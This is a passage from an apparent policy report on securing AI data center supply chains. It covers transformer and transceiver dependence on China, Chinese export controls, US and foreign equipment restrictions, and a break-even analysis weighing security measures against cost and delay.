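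*A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (Gordon 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, predicts that the shortage will last through 2030 despite the new plants. It recommends tax credits for transformer makers, worker training and a second American producer of the steel used in transformer cores. Without that producer, new factories would have to share one domestic supplier or pay tariffs on imported steel.

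Allied countries are already the main source of large transformers for the United States. Imports make up about 80% of the large transformers Americans buy, mostly from Mexico, South Korea and other countries, according to Zhao. Digital Watch also lists Canada. Switching to these suppliers doesn't require a new industry, but it doesn't shorten wait times, which already reflect their factories' output. American tariffs also raise the price of their transformers.

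China seems to have spare capacity, since US purchases of its high-power transformers rose more than fivefold between 2022 and 2025. Gordon argues that security restrictions should distinguish parts that can communicate remotely from steel cores and copper windings. Carnegie Mellon University's *Electrotech Moneyball* similarly warns in its foreword that treating the whole supply chain as an emergency would paralyse construction. A developer could order critical spare parts with a Chinese transformer and replace the transformer's monitor.

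A transformer that China has already delivered would keep working through a cutoff, so transformers are among the safest things to buy from a rival. But the August executive order on foreign power equipment may rule out some of these purchases, so a developer would need legal advice before relying on them.

### Spares and shared reserves

Standard designs would make reserves much cheaper. Suppose 20 campuses each have one critical transformer, with a 5% chance of failing during the wait for a replacement. If every transformer has a different design, the campuses need 20 spares to cover them all. If they all have the same design, three shared spares are enough 98% of the time.

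Gordon thinks a useful government reserve would be very difficult to create because most transformers are custom-built. Gordon prefers simpler designs where possible, rebates for replacing old units, and help for small utilities to join industry-run sharing programs. The example also assumes that failures are independent. If a war or a shared flaw disabled ten transformers at once, three spares would leave seven without a replacement.

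Identical electronics would make a shared flaw more likely. The safest approach is probably to standardise the core, windings and connections, but buy the monitors from several makers. Gordon also wants public funding for solid-state transformers, which use power chips to convert electricity and could suit data centers. They might ease the shortage, but they need software to work, so someone could reprogram what is now one of the safest parts of a site.

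### Transceivers and batteries

To replace Chinese transceivers, other makers would have to almost triple their output, because Chinese companies ship nearly two-thirds of the modules for data centers. The whole industry's shipments grew about 3.5-fold between 2023 and 2026, which suggests that other makers could do this in a few years, but not in a few months. Lasers may be less of an obstacle than they seem, because companies outside China have most of the capacity to make the scarcest types and could presumably sell other module makers the lasers that now go to Chinese ones.

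*US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers* (Liu, 2026) reports that American curbs on new Chinese modules would send orders to suppliers elsewhere. Those suppliers would have a reason to expand, but buyers might pay more in the meantime. China Money Network (2026) reports that a ban could raise costs and strain an already tight market. Much of the new production would probably be in Southeast Asia, not in the United States.

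An operator can cheaply protect a working site by stockpiling spares while it keeps buying from China. If the site has 200,000 modules and 2% fail each year, 8,000 spares would last two years and add 4% to the original order. A half-built site is much more vulnerable to a cutoff because it still needs all 200,000 modules.

Moving battery production is harder. *America's Data Center Boom Must Not Depend on Chinese Batteries* (Edmondson and Bazilian, 2026) argues that the United States should build its own supply chain. But a new factory in the United States, South Korea or Japan would move only the last steps of making lithium iron phosphate cells, because nearly all the cathode material for them comes from China. Operators can use lead-acid batteries in uninterruptible power supplies, but these are a poor substitute in large storage systems that charge and discharge every day. Operators can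 also stockpile lithium cells, though the cells slowly lose capacity in storage.

### China's export controls

In October 2025 China showed how it could use this position by announcing controls on more rare earths, on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, and on battery goods. The battery rules required licences for cathode materials, graphite anodes, production equipment, and lithium-ion cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*.

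Lithium iron phosphate cells generally store well under 300 watt-hours per kilogram, so China could have kept exporting the usual cells for data center storage without a licence. The rules would have mainly hurt companies trying to make batteries outside China, because they need the materials and machines.

China suspended the October controls in November 2025, after trade talks with the United States. The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026, but the day before, China extended it by two months while the countries negotiated a broader deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports a separate pause on export controls for metals used in chips.

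| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| October 2025 controls on five more rare earths, foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, and battery goods | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
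| Ban on sales of dual-use goods to the US military | In force |

Some older battery controls may also still apply. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China extends export controls to lithium ion batteries and battery materials* mentions existing rules on lithium iron phosphate cathodes and lithium processing technology. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls on certain critical minerals* doesn't list these rules among the suspended measures.

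The licences still in force also matter for data centers because they cover yttrium, which manufacturers use in heat-resistant coatings for turbine blades. *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) warns that the rush to buy gas turbines has made the AI industry reliant on Chinese yttrium. A developer who installs turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection may therefore replace one vulnerable supply chain with another.

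Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who describes the latest pause on chip metals as "continued goodwill and flexibility". Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) treats the rare earth extension as a reminder that China can end the truce. These readings could both be right. Companies that depend on these goods should probably buy production equipment and fill a warehouse now, because two months is enough time for that but far too little to build a factory.

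### A coalition of democracies

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), another Carnegie paper, proposes that democracies build AI data centers and secure their supply chains together, through a loose network rather than a formal organisation. Together, its members already control most of the advanced chip industry and have more land, electricity and capital than the United States alone.

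Members would speed up security reviews of each other's investments and lower trade barriers. For minerals, where China dominates processing, large buyers such as India, Japan and the United States would offer guaranteed purchases and insurance against price swings, while South Korea could provide cheap finance. Members could also get preferential access to advanced chips. For scarce grid equipment, Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest tax incentives, loans and purchase guarantees, but only after governments check that a shortage of money, rather than of workers or materials, is holding back supply. They are wary of letting officials decide which customers get transformers first.

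The biggest threat to the plan may be the United States, its intended leader. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that tariffs on allies and erratic diplomacy could easily disrupt the coalition, and admit that allies understandably doubt American reliability. The US government has its own AI supply chain initiative, Pax Silica, but its data center plans may focus largely on the Gulf states. Slow construction is another obstacle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, but 42 months in Germany.

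The coalition would also do less for electrical equipment than for chips. A data center in Finland or Canada needs transformers from much the same factories as one in Texas, so spreading sites across more countries doesn't reduce demand on those factories. Members would probably gain more by agreeing on a few standard transformer designs and guaranteeing orders to new transformer factories and core steel producers in whichever member countries could start production soonest.

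## Government restrictions on foreign equipment

A buyer can exclude a supplier only from its own sites, so keeping that supplier out of every site in the country takes government action. During 2026 the US government restricted foreign routers, inverters and grid equipment, and it considered restricting Chinese optical transceivers. Officials wrote most of these measures with phone networks, homes or the power grid in mind, so they cover AI data centers unevenly.

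### Choices in writing a restriction

Officials first have to decide what makes equipment foreign. The TeraHop transceiver described earlier comes from a Chinese-owned company, contains an American signal-processing chip and is assembled in Malaysia. A rule against Chinese companies would block it, but a rule against goods made in China would not. Whether a rule against Chinese chips would block it depends on who made its small controller. After news of a possible transceiver ban, I-Connect007 noted that "Chinese manufacturers" could refer to a company's nationality, whether it is on a government list or where its factory is.

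Governments can restrict equipment based on who owns the manufacturer, where the equipment was made, or what parts it contains. Companies can't avoid an ownership rule by moving a factory, but officials have to work out who owns whom. Customs officers can apply a location rule more easily, though it can penalise factories in allied countries and miss Chinese-owned factories outside China. A rule about parts matches the tampering risk most closely, but it works only if manufacturers know what is in their products, and the Pentagon's suppliers often didn't.

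A rule for new purchases costs much less than one for installed equipment because operators don't have to shut anything down, but it leaves the existing risk in place. In April 2026, FDD (2026) complained that older products from Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision were still eligible for use in the United States because the FCC, the communications regulator, had approved them before restricting those companies. On June 26, the FCC moved to bar imports of these older models, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).

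Restrictions also differ in whether officials must show that a supplier is dangerous or the supplier must show that it is safe. Under a blacklist, a new company can sell freely until officials identify it as dangerous, while an approved list bars every company until officials are satisfied, so an honest newcomer may wait months. The American rule on routers is close to an approved list, and it treats German and Chinese routers alike. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) explains that since March 2026, new foreign-made models can't get FCC approval unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security grants an exception.

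### What Executive Order 14420 prohibits

President Trump signed Executive Order 14420 on August 26, 2026. It declares a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, which is roughly the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. News stories called it a ban. But Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, points out that the order blocks no transaction until the Department of Energy (DOE) finds that the equipment poses a risk. Under the text of The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, a transaction is illegal only if it meets five conditions:

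1. The equipment is "foreign-produced", meaning that nobody manufactured, produced or assembled it in the United States.
2. It falls within the order's definition of bulk-power equipment.
3. Someone initiated the purchase, import, transfer or installation after August 26, and a foreign country or national has an interest in the property involved.
4. The Energy Secretary determines that a company tied to a "Covered Foreign Entity" designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment, one of its critical components, its software, or its maintenance or remote access.
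5. The Energy Secretary determines that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access or supply disruption, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on infrastructure or the economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security.

The Secretary must coordinate both determinations with the White House budget director and consult the Secretaries of War, Commerce and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. The order therefore puts the burden of proof on the government, although the law firm Pillsbury expects that DOE could make determinations for whole classes of transactions.

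Covered Foreign Entities include countries under a US arms embargo and the companies they control or have jurisdiction over. Martin counted 24 such countries in August, and China is the only one that sells the power industry a wide range of equipment. The Secretary can add others. A South Korean transformer would normally not meet the fourth condition, so it would stay legal. But the transformer might meet that condition if it came with a Chinese monitor that DOE considered a critical component.

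The fifth condition includes supply disruption, so DOE could prohibit a transformer with no software solely because China might stop selling transformers. This would be an odd remedy, because the ban would itself reduce the supply of transformers.

The first condition may leave a gap. If a factory in Texas installs Chinese battery modules and a Chinese controller in a steel container, the finished system is arguably not foreign-produced, because it was assembled in the United States. Pillsbury warns that a US-assembled product may still raise concerns because of its components, firmware or remote access. DOE might also treat the controller itself as listed equipment when it is imported, since the list includes industrial control systems.

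The order also doesn't define when someone "initiates" a transaction, and its prohibitions apply regardless of existing contracts. Pillsbury therefore advises companies not to assume that a signed purchase order protects a later import or installation. Large transformers often take more than two years to arrive, so a developer who ordered one in 2025 might still not know whether installing it in 2027 will be allowed.

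After making the same determinations, DOE can also require owners to identify, isolate, monitor, secure, disconnect, replace or remove equipment that they acquired or installed before the order. Before it requires isolation or anything more drastic, it must consider reliability, safety, the availability of secure replacements and the continuity of essential services. It can also phase in the requirements. This structure is sensible because DOE could order an owner to isolate a Chinese battery's controller without making them throw away the cells.

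DOE can approve a risky transaction on condition that the parties reduce the risk, and it can license transactions that would otherwise be illegal. It can also publish a list of pre-qualified equipment and vendors that are exempt from the prohibition, though it can still restrict them later. This list may matter more to developers than any other part of the order, because lenders will probably prefer equipment on it.

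The order gives DOE 120 days, until December 24, 2026, to publish rules "as needed". As of early December, DOE doesn't appear to have published them. It also has until February 22, 2027, to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules that would give priority to American-made energy equipment.

### Three tests of the order

Suppose a campus takes power at 138 kilovolts (kV) through a new Chinese transformer. The order defines lines of 69 kV or more as transmission, and it lists substation transformers. If the utility owns the substation, the order almost certainly covers the transformer. If the campus owns it, coverage depends on whether DOE considers a customer's substation necessary for operating the transmission network. Pillsbury doesn't think equipment is exempt just because it is on the customer's side of the meter, particularly if it connects at transmission voltage. A careful developer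 would assume the transformer is covered and ask about the pre-qualified list before ordering.

A Chinese battery system on the grid side that connects at 138 kV and helps stabilise the grid is clearly in scope, because the order names battery storage systems. If the same battery connected to a 13 kV neighbourhood line, the exclusion for local distribution would probably apply. The controller and the manufacturer's remote access would be the same, but any damage would usually be more local. The exclusion makes less sense if one manufacturer can switch off thousands of small batteries at once.

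The hardest case is an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) inside the server hall. The order lists UPS systems "supporting critical infrastructure" as well as backup generators, which sounds like a data center's backup power. However, the list begins with items used in bulk-power substations, control rooms or power stations, and a server hall is none of these, so the most natural reading excludes the UPS. DOE could argue that the words about critical infrastructure apply independently of the list's opening, and the muddled punctuation leaves some room for that argument. Pillsbury also mentions support for critical infrastructure as a reason equipment behind the meter might be in scope.

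The UPS probably also falls outside the FCC's restriction on grid-connected inverters, so neither measure clearly covers the power electronics closest to the servers. The order may not apply at all to an off-grid campus with its own turbines, because nothing on the site belongs to an interconnected network.

### What happened to the 2020 order

Trump signed a similar order, Executive Order 13920, on May 1, 2020. It used the same 69 kV threshold and much of the same equipment list. The new order adds inverters, battery systems, UPS systems and small generators. *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, highlights the new references to software, maintenance services and remote access. These references are probably the biggest improvement, because much of the risk comes from ordinary remote maintenance.

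Martin recalls that the 2020 order was unclear about what was illegal and that the government never fully implemented it. Soon after Trump signed it, DOE told companies that it had not yet prohibited any equipment and that immediate action might be unnecessary. In December 2020, DOE barred some utilities that serve military sites from buying certain Chinese equipment. President Biden suspended the executive order on taking office in January 2021, and DOE revoked its prohibition that April.

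The order still affected private contracts. Some lenders and investors made developers promise to pay to replace any equipment the government later judged dangerous, and Martin reports that these clauses remain in many financing documents. Companies also briefly bought less Chinese equipment, especially transformers and batteries. A vague order can therefore change what companies buy, but they may avoid equipment because it sounds risky to lenders, whether or not it is dangerous.

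The new order could end the same way. In 2020 the official in charge expected that working out the pre-qualification process alone would take five months, which is longer than the 120 days DOE now has to write all its rules. Pillsbury expects staff shortages to make DOE use all of that time.

### What the FCC has adopted

The FCC approves electronic devices that can emit radio-frequency energy, a category that includes most digital equipment. It refuses approval to equipment on its Covered List, but it can add equipment to the list only after Congress or a national security body in the executive branch determines that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. A decision to list Chinese transceivers would therefore depend on the White House and the security agencies as much as on the FCC.

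The FCC's list used to name companies, such as Huawei. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes a recent shift to whole categories of products, starting with foreign-made drones in December 2025. Routers followed in March 2026. In July the FCC (2026) added foreign-made inverters and advanced robots after a White House group sent it two determinations. Models the FCC approved before July 28 may be exempt, according to Pillsbury. On August 20 the FCC (2026) announced a change to the inverter entry after a new determination by the Department of War.

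The FCC's most important measure for data center hardware is FCC 26-50, adopted on July 22 and in effect since October 13 (Pillsbury, 2026). Before this order, a company could usually put a chip from a listed manufacturer into its own product and still get approval. The FCC now rejects a product that contains a "logic-bearing" hardware component from a listed company if it would have rejected the same product made entirely by that company. For example, a network switch with a Huawei processor is ineligible even if an American company designed and assembled it.

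A component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, or if it uses radio-frequency energy to process data. Battery cells and bare motors are exempt, but the electronics that manage a battery usually aren't, and a motor's controller probably isn't. The FCC also names BMCs as logic-bearing components. This definition is close to asking whether anyone can reprogram a part, which makes it much better suited to addressing tampering than a rule based on where a product is assembled.

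The FCC also limited the rule to new approvals and let pending applications go ahead. It decided not to ban listed companies' software and firmware for now, citing little support from commenters and difficulties with enforcement. It also declined to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, so a chip from a Chinese company that isn't on the Covered List is still allowed, however much control the chip has over the device.

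The FCC takes conflicting positions on a wider ban in the same document. In its economic analysis, it concludes that prohibiting all components from listed companies would force redesigns and cause shortages out of proportion to the security benefit. A few pages later, it proposes to prohibit approval of devices that contain any component from a listed company, and asks whether it has the authority to include screws and nails. The FCC may only be inviting arguments, but manufacturers can't easily plan around both positions.

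### Where the transceiver ban stands

The United States had no general ban on Chinese transceivers in force in early December 2026. Reuters reported on August 4 that the administration was drafting one for new models. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cited three industry officials who said the administration might use the Covered List. *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that officials wanted the rule to take effect before the end of the year.

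In September, several outlets reported that the FCC's final equipment rules left out Chinese optical transceivers. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) cited the *South China Morning Post*, and *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported the same in its headline. These stories probably refer to FCC 26-50, which the FCC had adopted two weeks before Reuters reported the separate ban. If so, the omission is weak evidence that officials had dropped the ban. The FCC was still working on the ban in November, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

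| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on Chinese transceivers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on importing new models | Reported from unnamed sources; no public FCC action found | None yet |
| Limiting the ban to modules of 3.2 terabits per second | Reported as under consideration | Would spare the modules that sites use today |
| Bills of materials, possibly limited to parts such as transceivers | Proposed in FCC 26-50; the comment period has closed | Disclosure of makers and origins |
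| Ban on devices with any component from a listed company | Proposed in FCC 26-50; the comment period has closed | Only where a listed company is involved |
| Ban on devices with logic-bearing parts from a listed company | Adopted; in force since October 13 | Only where a listed company is involved |
| Bill to keep them out of sensitive federal systems | Introduced in September | Federal purchases only |

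Innolight, the largest Chinese maker, is on a different list, the Pentagon's list of companies with military ties. That listing doesn't by itself stop the FCC from approving its products.

The 3.2-terabit threshold would be a significant concession. Modules at that speed would carry four times as much data as today's 800-gigabit ones. AsiaOne's story cites a Morgan Stanley note that expects production to increase in 2028 and installation to become widespread in 2029. American manufacturers would gain time to expand, and sites under construction could keep buying what they need. But if Chinese transceivers are dangerous now, the threshold would leave that danger in place throughout the present build-out. It makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on China than as protection against tampering.

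### Were the limits shelved?

Early in 2026, press reports citing unnamed sources said the administration had shelved limits on Chinese data center equipment ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. No such limits appear to have taken effect before the presidents met in Beijing in May, which is consistent with a pause. By August the administration was considering limits again. Martin wrote that, besides the transceiver draft, it was considering a ban on Chinese equipment in data centers similar to its order on grid equipment.

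This doesn't show that the meeting caused the pause. Industry lobbying or a lack of staff could also have caused it. There was also no general truce, since the FCC restricted foreign routers in March, less than two months before the Beijing summit. The public record supports only that officials held back one set of measures for some months and then returned to it. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the transceiver ban was still unpublished.

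### Commerce Department powers and defense bills

The Commerce Department's powers may be the best suited to data centers. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls or has jurisdiction over. The department can act on hardware, software and services, whether or not they are linked to radio approval or the high-voltage grid. Wiley sees similarities between this program and Executive Order 14420, and suggests that DOE could run its own program the same way.

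Commerce used these powers in 2024 to ban software from the Russian security company Kaspersky. In January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. The car rule covers particular systems and gives manufacturers until the 2027 model year to change their software and the 2030 model year to change their hardware. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a similar rule for data centers, but one could cover BMCs, cooling controllers and battery electronics, with a separate deadline for each, and leave out pipes, racks and battery cells.

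Congress often restricts foreign equipment through its annual defense bills. The 2019 act named Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, whose equipment later went onto the FCC's Covered List. The 2023 act restricts federal purchases of products with chips from certain Chinese companies. One commenter asked the FCC to add those chipmakers to the Covered List, but the FCC replied that it lacked the authority. The 2024 act will stop the Pentagon from buying batteries made by CATL and several other Chinese manufacturers, starting in October 2027.

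These purchasing rules don't apply to a data center with only private tenants. They can still affect private sites, because a cloud company that sells to the government may prefer to buy the same equipment for all its customers. The bipartisan transceiver bill introduced in September would work the same way, and lawmakers could attach it to a defense bill, as they did with earlier restrictions.

### Europe, Britain and China

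In 2020 the European Union advised member states to assess the suppliers of their 5G mobile networks and restrict high-risk ones in sensitive parts of those networks. Governments decided how far to go, and many did little. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would make such restrictions binding and extend them to other critical sectors, including electricity and cloud computing. The European Parliament and member governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law. It could eventually give Europe a more consistent system than the American one, in which three agencies each regulate part of the same data center.

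Britain can designate a vendor and then direct telecoms companies to stop using the vendor's equipment. In 2022 it used this power to require operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The long deadline let operators replace much of the equipment as it aged, but they had to keep relying on it in the meantime. The power covers public telecoms networks, so it doesn't reach a private AI data center. A bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would regulate large data centers and let regulators designate their critical suppliers, but it doesn't focus on suppliers' nationality.

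China also restricts foreign equipment. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. This approach is practical because changing suppliers gets harder as construction progresses. The American measures have no similar rule, and DOE could adopt one for transformers already on order.

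The Chinese rule also serves industrial policy by guaranteeing customers for companies such as Huawei. American officials similarly combine security and industrial arguments. The FCC acknowledges that recent national security determinations reflect concerns about dependence on foreign suppliers as well as direct attacks. Both concerns are reasonable, but a restriction that helps domestic manufacturers is easy to defend on security grounds even when it does little to improve security.

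### Industry's objections and the replies

Microsoft and other companies lobbied the White House against the transceiver ban within weeks of the first report. Microsoft has 35 American data centers under construction and another 134 planned, according to AsiaOne. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbies for technology companies, said a ban could nearly halt construction. Many cloud companies have already bought their accelerators, which would sit idle without transceivers to connect them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that the largest American cloud companies might bear the cost.

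Supporters reply that the current dependence on Chinese suppliers is itself the problem. The House Select Committee on China wants the FCC to keep new Chinese-linked transceivers out of American networks, and argues that a company on the Pentagon's list shouldn't be wiring data centers. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk". But the Foundation for American Innovation, whose report the committee was responding to, found that the American makers Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace Chinese suppliers. The lobbyists are probably right about a sudden ban, but their argument is much weaker against a ban that starts in 2028.

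ITI objected to FCC 26-50 because it considered broad categories such as "logic-bearing hardware" unworkable, and the wireless industry group CTIA said the term was too vague for companies to know what was prohibited. The FCC responded by adapting a definition its rules already used for digital devices. Others objected that nobody could trace so many parts. The FCC answered that bills of materials are already common, and that manufacturers should pay for the checks because customers can't inspect the chips themselves. That answer is convincing when manufacturers only have to look for parts from a short list of companies, but it would be less so if the FCC extended the rule to every supplier under Chinese jurisdiction.

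### How restrictions fail

Courts can strike down a restriction because its wording is vague. The FCC once restricted Hikvision and Dahua cameras using a definition of "critical infrastructure" that included anything "connected to" a long list of sectors and functions. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the definition because it covered nearly everything, and the FCC did not replace it until July 2026. Executive Order 14420 uses the same phrase for UPS systems without defining it, which could cause a similar dispute.

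Restrictions can also start out too broad. According to Morrison Foerster, the FCC had to amend its drone entry for this reason. The first exemptions came 16 days after the listing.

It is hard to stop suppliers from rerouting restricted equipment. *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that resellers, relabelled parts and subsidiaries routinely undercut such bans. A company can move final assembly to avoid a location rule, or sell through a new brand to avoid a company rule. The FCC has proposed requiring each applicant to name every company that produced its device, and it asks whether applicants should also disclose all electrically identical products. This would help investigators find copies of a restricted device, but only when applicants tell the truth, so it would also be useful to buy devices at random and take them apart.

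Repeated waivers can gradually undo a restriction. The first drone exemptions were due to end in January 2027, and officials have already extended them by a year. Within a month of restricting foreign routers, the FCC announced exceptions for models from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon's eero. It later allowed some hardware changes to older routers for a year because of parts shortages. Each decision may have been reasonable, but companies that expect another extension have little reason to find a new supplier. A waiver that required proof of progress, such as a signed contract with another factory, would be harder to renew automatically.

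Some waivers fix a mistake in the rule. In its previous order, the FCC (2025) barred changes to older equipment that had since become restricted. Without a waiver, this ban would have blocked security updates for foreign drones and routers that people already owned, leaving the devices more exposed to attack. The waivers for these updates last until 2029, and the FCC proposes making them permanent. Any restriction on data center controllers should allow security updates from the start.

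Chinese retaliation is the hardest problem to predict. The Chinese embassy has promised to protect Chinese companies' interests if the United States restricts transceivers. But China extended the pause on its metal export controls even after new American chip rules in November, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the chip rules, and President Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. China may therefore tolerate a narrow restriction more readily than a broad one.

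DOE's grid rules are due on December 24, 17 days before China's suspension of its October 2025 controls on rare earths and battery goods ends. If DOE prohibited most Chinese batteries and China responded by restoring those controls, American factories could lose the materials and machines they need to make replacements. DOE could lower this risk by first restricting control electronics and remote access, which other suppliers can replace more easily than battery cells.

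## Weighing security against cost and delay

Security can make an AI data center more expensive in four ways. Some components cost more, testing takes staff and equipment, some protections slow the computers down, and some postpone the opening. At a very large site, the delay can easily cost more than the other three combined.

Estimates of the cost of building a one-gigawatt site range from about $35 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI puts the typical figure at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thinks Nvidia was anticipating more expensive chips. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion,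 according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

More expensive components add little to these totals. Chinese transceivers sell for about three-quarters of the average price of others, so switching raises the price by roughly a third. Large data centers can need millions of transceivers, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft закликає Трампа не блокувати китайські деталі через загрозу зриву запуску дата-центрів* (2026). If a site needs one million and Chinese transceivers cost $600 each (an assumed price), switching adds $200 million, or less than half a percent of Epoch AI's total. Safer pump controllers and transformer monitors would add much less, because a site has far fewer of them.

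Testing would cost even less, at $15 million a year for fifty specialists at $300,000 each. Some tests also destroy the part. Bernstein puts the computing hardware in a 72-accelerator rack at $3.4 million, or about $47,000 per accelerator, so destroying the 299-unit sample calculated earlier would cost $14 million.

Lost performance can cost more than a protection's price or the delay it causes. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of the hardware spread over its life. A protection that slows the whole site by 1% wastes about $85 million a year, and a 5% slowdown wastes about $425 million. Some protections also rule out certain ways of working. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires the systems that hold the most sensitive model weights to sit in one building with a strict limit on outgoing data. Anything above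 the limit must leave on encrypted physical media. The standard concedes that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, in which case a company that had planned to do so would lose much more than it would from a slowdown of a few percent.

### What a month of delay costs

The most detailed estimate of the cost of delay comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who modelled a 100 MW site in the United States that earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A three-month delay lowers the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by $178 million, and a one-year delay lowers it by $543 million. If these losses scale with size, a one-gigawatt site loses about $590 million of value for each month of a three-month delay.

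That is much less than the nearly $2 billion a month the larger site would earn, because a late site still earns most of its revenue eventually. Its owner can also postpone buying the chips, which usually arrive near the end of construction. If the chips are already on site, they lose value while they wait, and the cost of delay rises toward $2 billion a month.

Other estimates differ mostly because they measure different companies' losses. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, a newsletter by occamedge, estimates contracted revenue of about $150 million per gigawatt-month for a developer that only rents out the building. At the high end, SemiAnalysis reports that customers pay up to $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month, for a gigawatt of computing that is available soon. Because that price reflects unusual scarcity, it is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical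 loss.

Delays may hurt small developers most in proportion to their size. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* gives the example of a 60 MW site whose annual return falls from 17.1% to 12.6% after a three-month delay, and to 8.8% after six months. The drop is far steeper than in the Carnegie model, where a three-month delay costs under 2% of the site's lifetime value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume an owner that pays from its own cash, whereas a developer with large loans must keep paying interest on an empty building.

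### The break-even chance

A buyer can compare these costs with the harm that a measure prevents. Suppose the measure adds *C* to the cost of the site and causes a delay that costs *D*. The harm would cost *L*, and the measure removes a share *r* of the risk. The measure is worth its price if the chance of the harm, *p*, over the life of the site is high enough:

*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*L* × *r*)

A security measure might cost $200 million, delay the site by two months at $500 million a month, and halve the risk of a $20 billion loss. The total cost is $1.2 billion and half the potential loss is $10 billion, so the measure pays for itself if the chance of the loss without it is above 12% over five years, or about 2.5% a year. If the measure causes no delay, it costs $200 million and the five-year threshold falls to 2%.

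The table keeps everything else the same and changes only the monthly cost of delay.

| Cost of delay for one gigawatt | Per month | Break-even chance with two months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's rent (occamedge) | $150 million | 5% |
| Round figure used above | $500 million | 12% |
| Owner's lost value, chips not yet bought (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | $590 million | 14% |
| Owner's full revenue, chips already idle (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | $2 billion | 42% |
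| Highest price for scarce computing (SemiAnalysis) | $4.2 billion | About 85% |

The range from 5% to 85% comes entirely from a number that companies can estimate fairly well for their own sites. Nobody knows the other important inputs nearly as well. There is no reliable count of supplier tampering from which to estimate *p*, and few measures have a published price. The share of risk removed, *r*, may be the most neglected input. If an attacker who can't get in through a BMC bribes an engineer instead, the measure might remove only 10% of the risk of theft, which would raise the 12% threshold to 60%.

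The calculation is still useful because it is easier to judge whether a chance is above or below 2% than to say exactly what it is. It also shows that buyers should assess measures one at a time. If a developer bundles a firmware check that causes no delay with a change of transceiver supplier that adds two months, the bundle may fail the test even though the firmware check would pass easily on its own.

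A security measure delays the opening only if the rest of the site has to wait for it. A developer that will wait two or three years for a transformer has plenty of time to test pump controllers. The same tests could cost hundreds of millions of dollars if staff began them on the day the site was otherwise ready. Starting security work early therefore avoids much of the apparent conflict between security and speed.

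### When the public bears the loss

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. IAPS values the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the table uses $500 million for the owner's loss from theft. For sabotage, it uses a six-month shutdown, the minimum Harris and Harris give for the cheap attack they describe. The $20 billion public loss is an assumption. The measure again costs $200 million and removes half the risk, and each month of delay costs $590 million.

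| Harm | Loss | Break-even chance, no delay | Break-even chance, two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, counting only the owner's loss | $500 million | 80% | Never pays |
| Six-month shutdown, counting only the owner's loss | About $12 billion | 3% | 23% |
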